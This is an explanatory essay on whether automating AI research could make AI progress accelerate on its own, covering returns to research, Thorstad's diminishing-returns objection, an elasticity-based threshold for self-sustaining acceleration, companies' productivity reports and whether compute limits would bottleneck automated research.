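The biggest problem is deciding what counts as effort, and better statistics can't fix it. Suppose the efficiency of chess software doubles in a year. The number of people working on the leading chess programs also doubles, but the number working on game-playing programs of all kinds rises by only 10 percent. The return is 1 by the first count and about 7 by the second. Both counts leave out the computers that programmers use for experiments. If those multiplied too, the true return is lower.

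Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of effort explained progress significantly better than a model in which effort has no effect. The records are too short and noisy to show how much research helps, so any single estimate of the return has a very wide margin of error, and the finding doesn't mean that research is useless.

The unit of progress also matters. A researcher has to decide whether to use efficiency measurements directly, take their logarithms or exponentiate them. Erdil and colleagues recommend the version for which exponential growth in effort should eventually produce exponential growth in the technology.

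In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) also drew on the historical record of software. Cunningham and colleagues note that, by both studies' estimates, algorithmic progress would not keep accelerating on its own if the number of human researchers stayed fixed. Eth and Davidson argue that this could change once AI does the research, because each gain in efficiency would then also add AI researchers.

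Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, modelled how much automating software research would speed up AI progress. The result depends on the return to software research, the initial speed-up from automation, how much researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, and how far software is from its limits. In their summary of the paper, they guess that better software alone has about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years into one.

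### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. He thinks this would be true whoever was fishing, so replacing human researchers with AI would not change it. He grants that AI could ease one cause of falling research productivity, the growing amount people must learn before they can contribute. But he argues that even a small decline in productivity would become very large when compounded over many cycles of self-improvement.

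Part of his argument is aimed at the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. Thorstad gives good evidence that recalcitrance rises. But if AI systems do the design work, optimization power rises too, and whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which rises faster.

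His main example, semiconductor research, does not support that conclusion. It has a return of about 5, so if AI research behaved the same way, progress would accelerate even as research productivity fell. His conclusion would follow if AI research behaved more like research in the economy as a whole.

Thorstad's stronger objection is that Chalmers's example of Alan Turing is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. A high return then is weak evidence that returns will stay high while intelligence grows by several orders of magnitude.

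In *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), Kirk-Giannini and Davidson answer Thorstad and other critics of the singularity hypothesis. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. They also cite evidence from machine learning that very fast growth is plausible, and develop a mathematical model of when to expect it.

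Thorstad is arguing against extremely rapid growth, such as that in Bostrom's model, where intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He accepts that falling productivity may not greatly hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. His objection is therefore much weaker against a speed-up that compresses three years of progress into one.

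### Three elasticities around the loop

Cunningham and colleagues calculated whether AI's contribution to its own research is already large enough to overcome rising difficulty. They ask whether progress would keep speeding up with no additional people or hardware, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition is that three elasticities multiply to more than one:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1.

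The first factor is the return already described. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, growing effort exactly offsets rising difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. λ/β can therefore be calculated by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort.

Cunningham and colleagues put the yearly gain in efficiency at threefold. They calculate the growth of effort by averaging the growth of its inputs, weighted by how much companies spend on each. Staff and the chips used for experiments have both roughly tripled each year, so effort has too. The return is therefore ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

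The third factor is about 6.5 when capability is defined as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This estimate comes from the slope relating the ECI to the logarithm of compute, and it assumes that a proportional improvement in algorithms helps as much as the same proportional increase in compute.

Nobody has measured the second factor properly, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large it would have to be. With the other two factors at 1 and 6.5, it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a gain of one ECI point must raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

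The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, nobody had shown conclusively that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published in 2026, its engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. If that entire gain came with those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent (the 16th root of four is about 1.09).

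Over the whole period, with a slope of 6.5, a rise of 16 points corresponds to about a twelvefold gain in efficiency. Since the return to research is 1, research productivity would also have had to rise twelvefold to keep the growth rate from falling without extra people or hardware, but even by the engineers' own account it rose only fourfold.

Measuring capability on a different scale would not change this result, because the second and third factors would change in opposite directions and their product would stay the same.

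### How firm the 15 percent is

The threshold depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table shows the threshold for several rates, with the growth of research effort held at threefold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Elasticity needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 0.42 |
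| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 6 times | 1.63 | 0.09 |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 0.07 |

The observed gain of 9 percent per point is an elasticity of about 0.087. This is far below the threshold if efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, nearly meets it at sixfold and exceeds it at tenfold. The conclusion that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration therefore depends on how fast efficiency grows, which is uncertain. However, a company whose efficiency grew tenfold in a year had probably also increased its research effort more than threefold, which would lower the return.

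The 9 percent figure is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain in productivity is very likely an overestimate, and engineers' work is only part of research. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points.

However, the recent gain per point could be higher than the average. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

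Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the second factor from what companies spend. An efficient company spends more on inputs that contribute more, so the share of its research budget that goes to running AI models indicates how much those models contribute. They multiply this share by an exponent for how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. They put the exponent at 0.15 to 0.3, based on a 2023 study. With an exponent of 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running models to reach the threshold, and with 0.15, even the whole budget would not be enough.

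OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 percent, it was at most 1 percent at the start of the year. By this method, AI's contribution at that point was far below the threshold but growing extremely fast. An up-to-date exponent would probably give a higher estimate, because the models in the 2023 study could do very little research.

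The calculation also leaves out the extra chips that companies buy as better AI brings in more revenue. Including this feedback loop makes acceleration easier to achieve, though the loop works more slowly because companies need time to build data centres.

Acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose two processes each use half the computation in training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates all the computation that process needs, the total falls only by half. Software that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can likewise improve only twofold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts of the work it is good at, after which further gains depend on progress on the rest.

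### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies have published several measures of how much AI contributes to their research. At Anthropic, the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The company also compared its models with human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 chose better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

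Writing more code doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, experienced programmers believed AI was speeding them up when it was making them 19 percent slower on complex tasks. The experiment took place in early 2025, so it is weak evidence about today's models, but it is a good reason to discount self-reported gains.

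The companies report that in tests of particular skills, models generally beat people at optimization problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but do poorly at complicated debugging.

METR tested how quickly AI's research gains diminish in a competition to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Interviews with human contributors suggested that each 1 percent speed-up cost about $2,500 of their labour. An AI agent found its first improvements much more cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare this to picking apples, with agents quickly picking the low-hanging ones. This result comes from a single run by one agent, but it shows how AI can contribute a lot to research without being able to take it over.

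Forecasts also vary widely. In 2025 METR asked how likely AI progress was to triple in speed by 2029, so that six years of past progress would take only two. AI experts gave a median answer of 20 percent, while superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, gave 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

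### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Researchers rarely know whether an idea for improving AI works until they have trained a model with it. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research compute for the final training of models it released, and the rest for experiments and other training. If progress depends on experiments, a company with a million AI systems doing research but no additional chips might find that most of them were waiting for compute.

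Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A common formula for research output R, with equal weight on labour L and experimental compute E, is

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(L × E). The table shows how much research output rises if AI multiplies the supply of labour while compute stays fixed.

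| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| Close to 0 | No change | No change |

If σ is below 1, adding labour can raise output only up to a limit. At σ = 0.5, even unlimited labour would only double output.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They looked at how companies changed their mix of researchers and compute as wages and the price of compute changed. Researchers and compute are good substitutes if companies shift heavily towards compute when it gets cheaper relative to wages, but companies need both if the mix hardly changes.

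Two models lead to opposite conclusions about whether research labour can substitute for compute. In the first, which counts all research compute alike, the two are strong substitutes, so AI researchers could speed up progress without many more chips. The second accounts for the rising cost of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. In that model, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is close to zero, so extra researchers add almost nothing without more compute.

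The choice between the models depends on whether small experiments reliably predict what works in large training runs. If they don't, the number of useful experiments may be falling even as companies buy more chips. The world's computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year and the compute used in the largest runs is growing fivefold, so the number of full-size experiments that the world's chips could run falls by about a third each year. Whitfill and Wu had only limited data on wages and research compute, and they can't determine from their results which model is right. Tadepalli's model of an intelligence explosion omits this problem and covers only whether AI can replace human labour.

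In a summary of their work on automated AI research, Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If efficiency triples, a company can train three times as many test models of a given ability on the same chips. This helps most if researchers can keep learning from models of that ability. If they always need to test ideas on models as large as the latest ones, each experiment uses as much compute as before.

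Algorithms that help mainly in very large training runs would make a chip shortage worse. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found so many of them because they expected to have more compute every year. A company with a fixed supply would have good reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs, as university laboratories already do.
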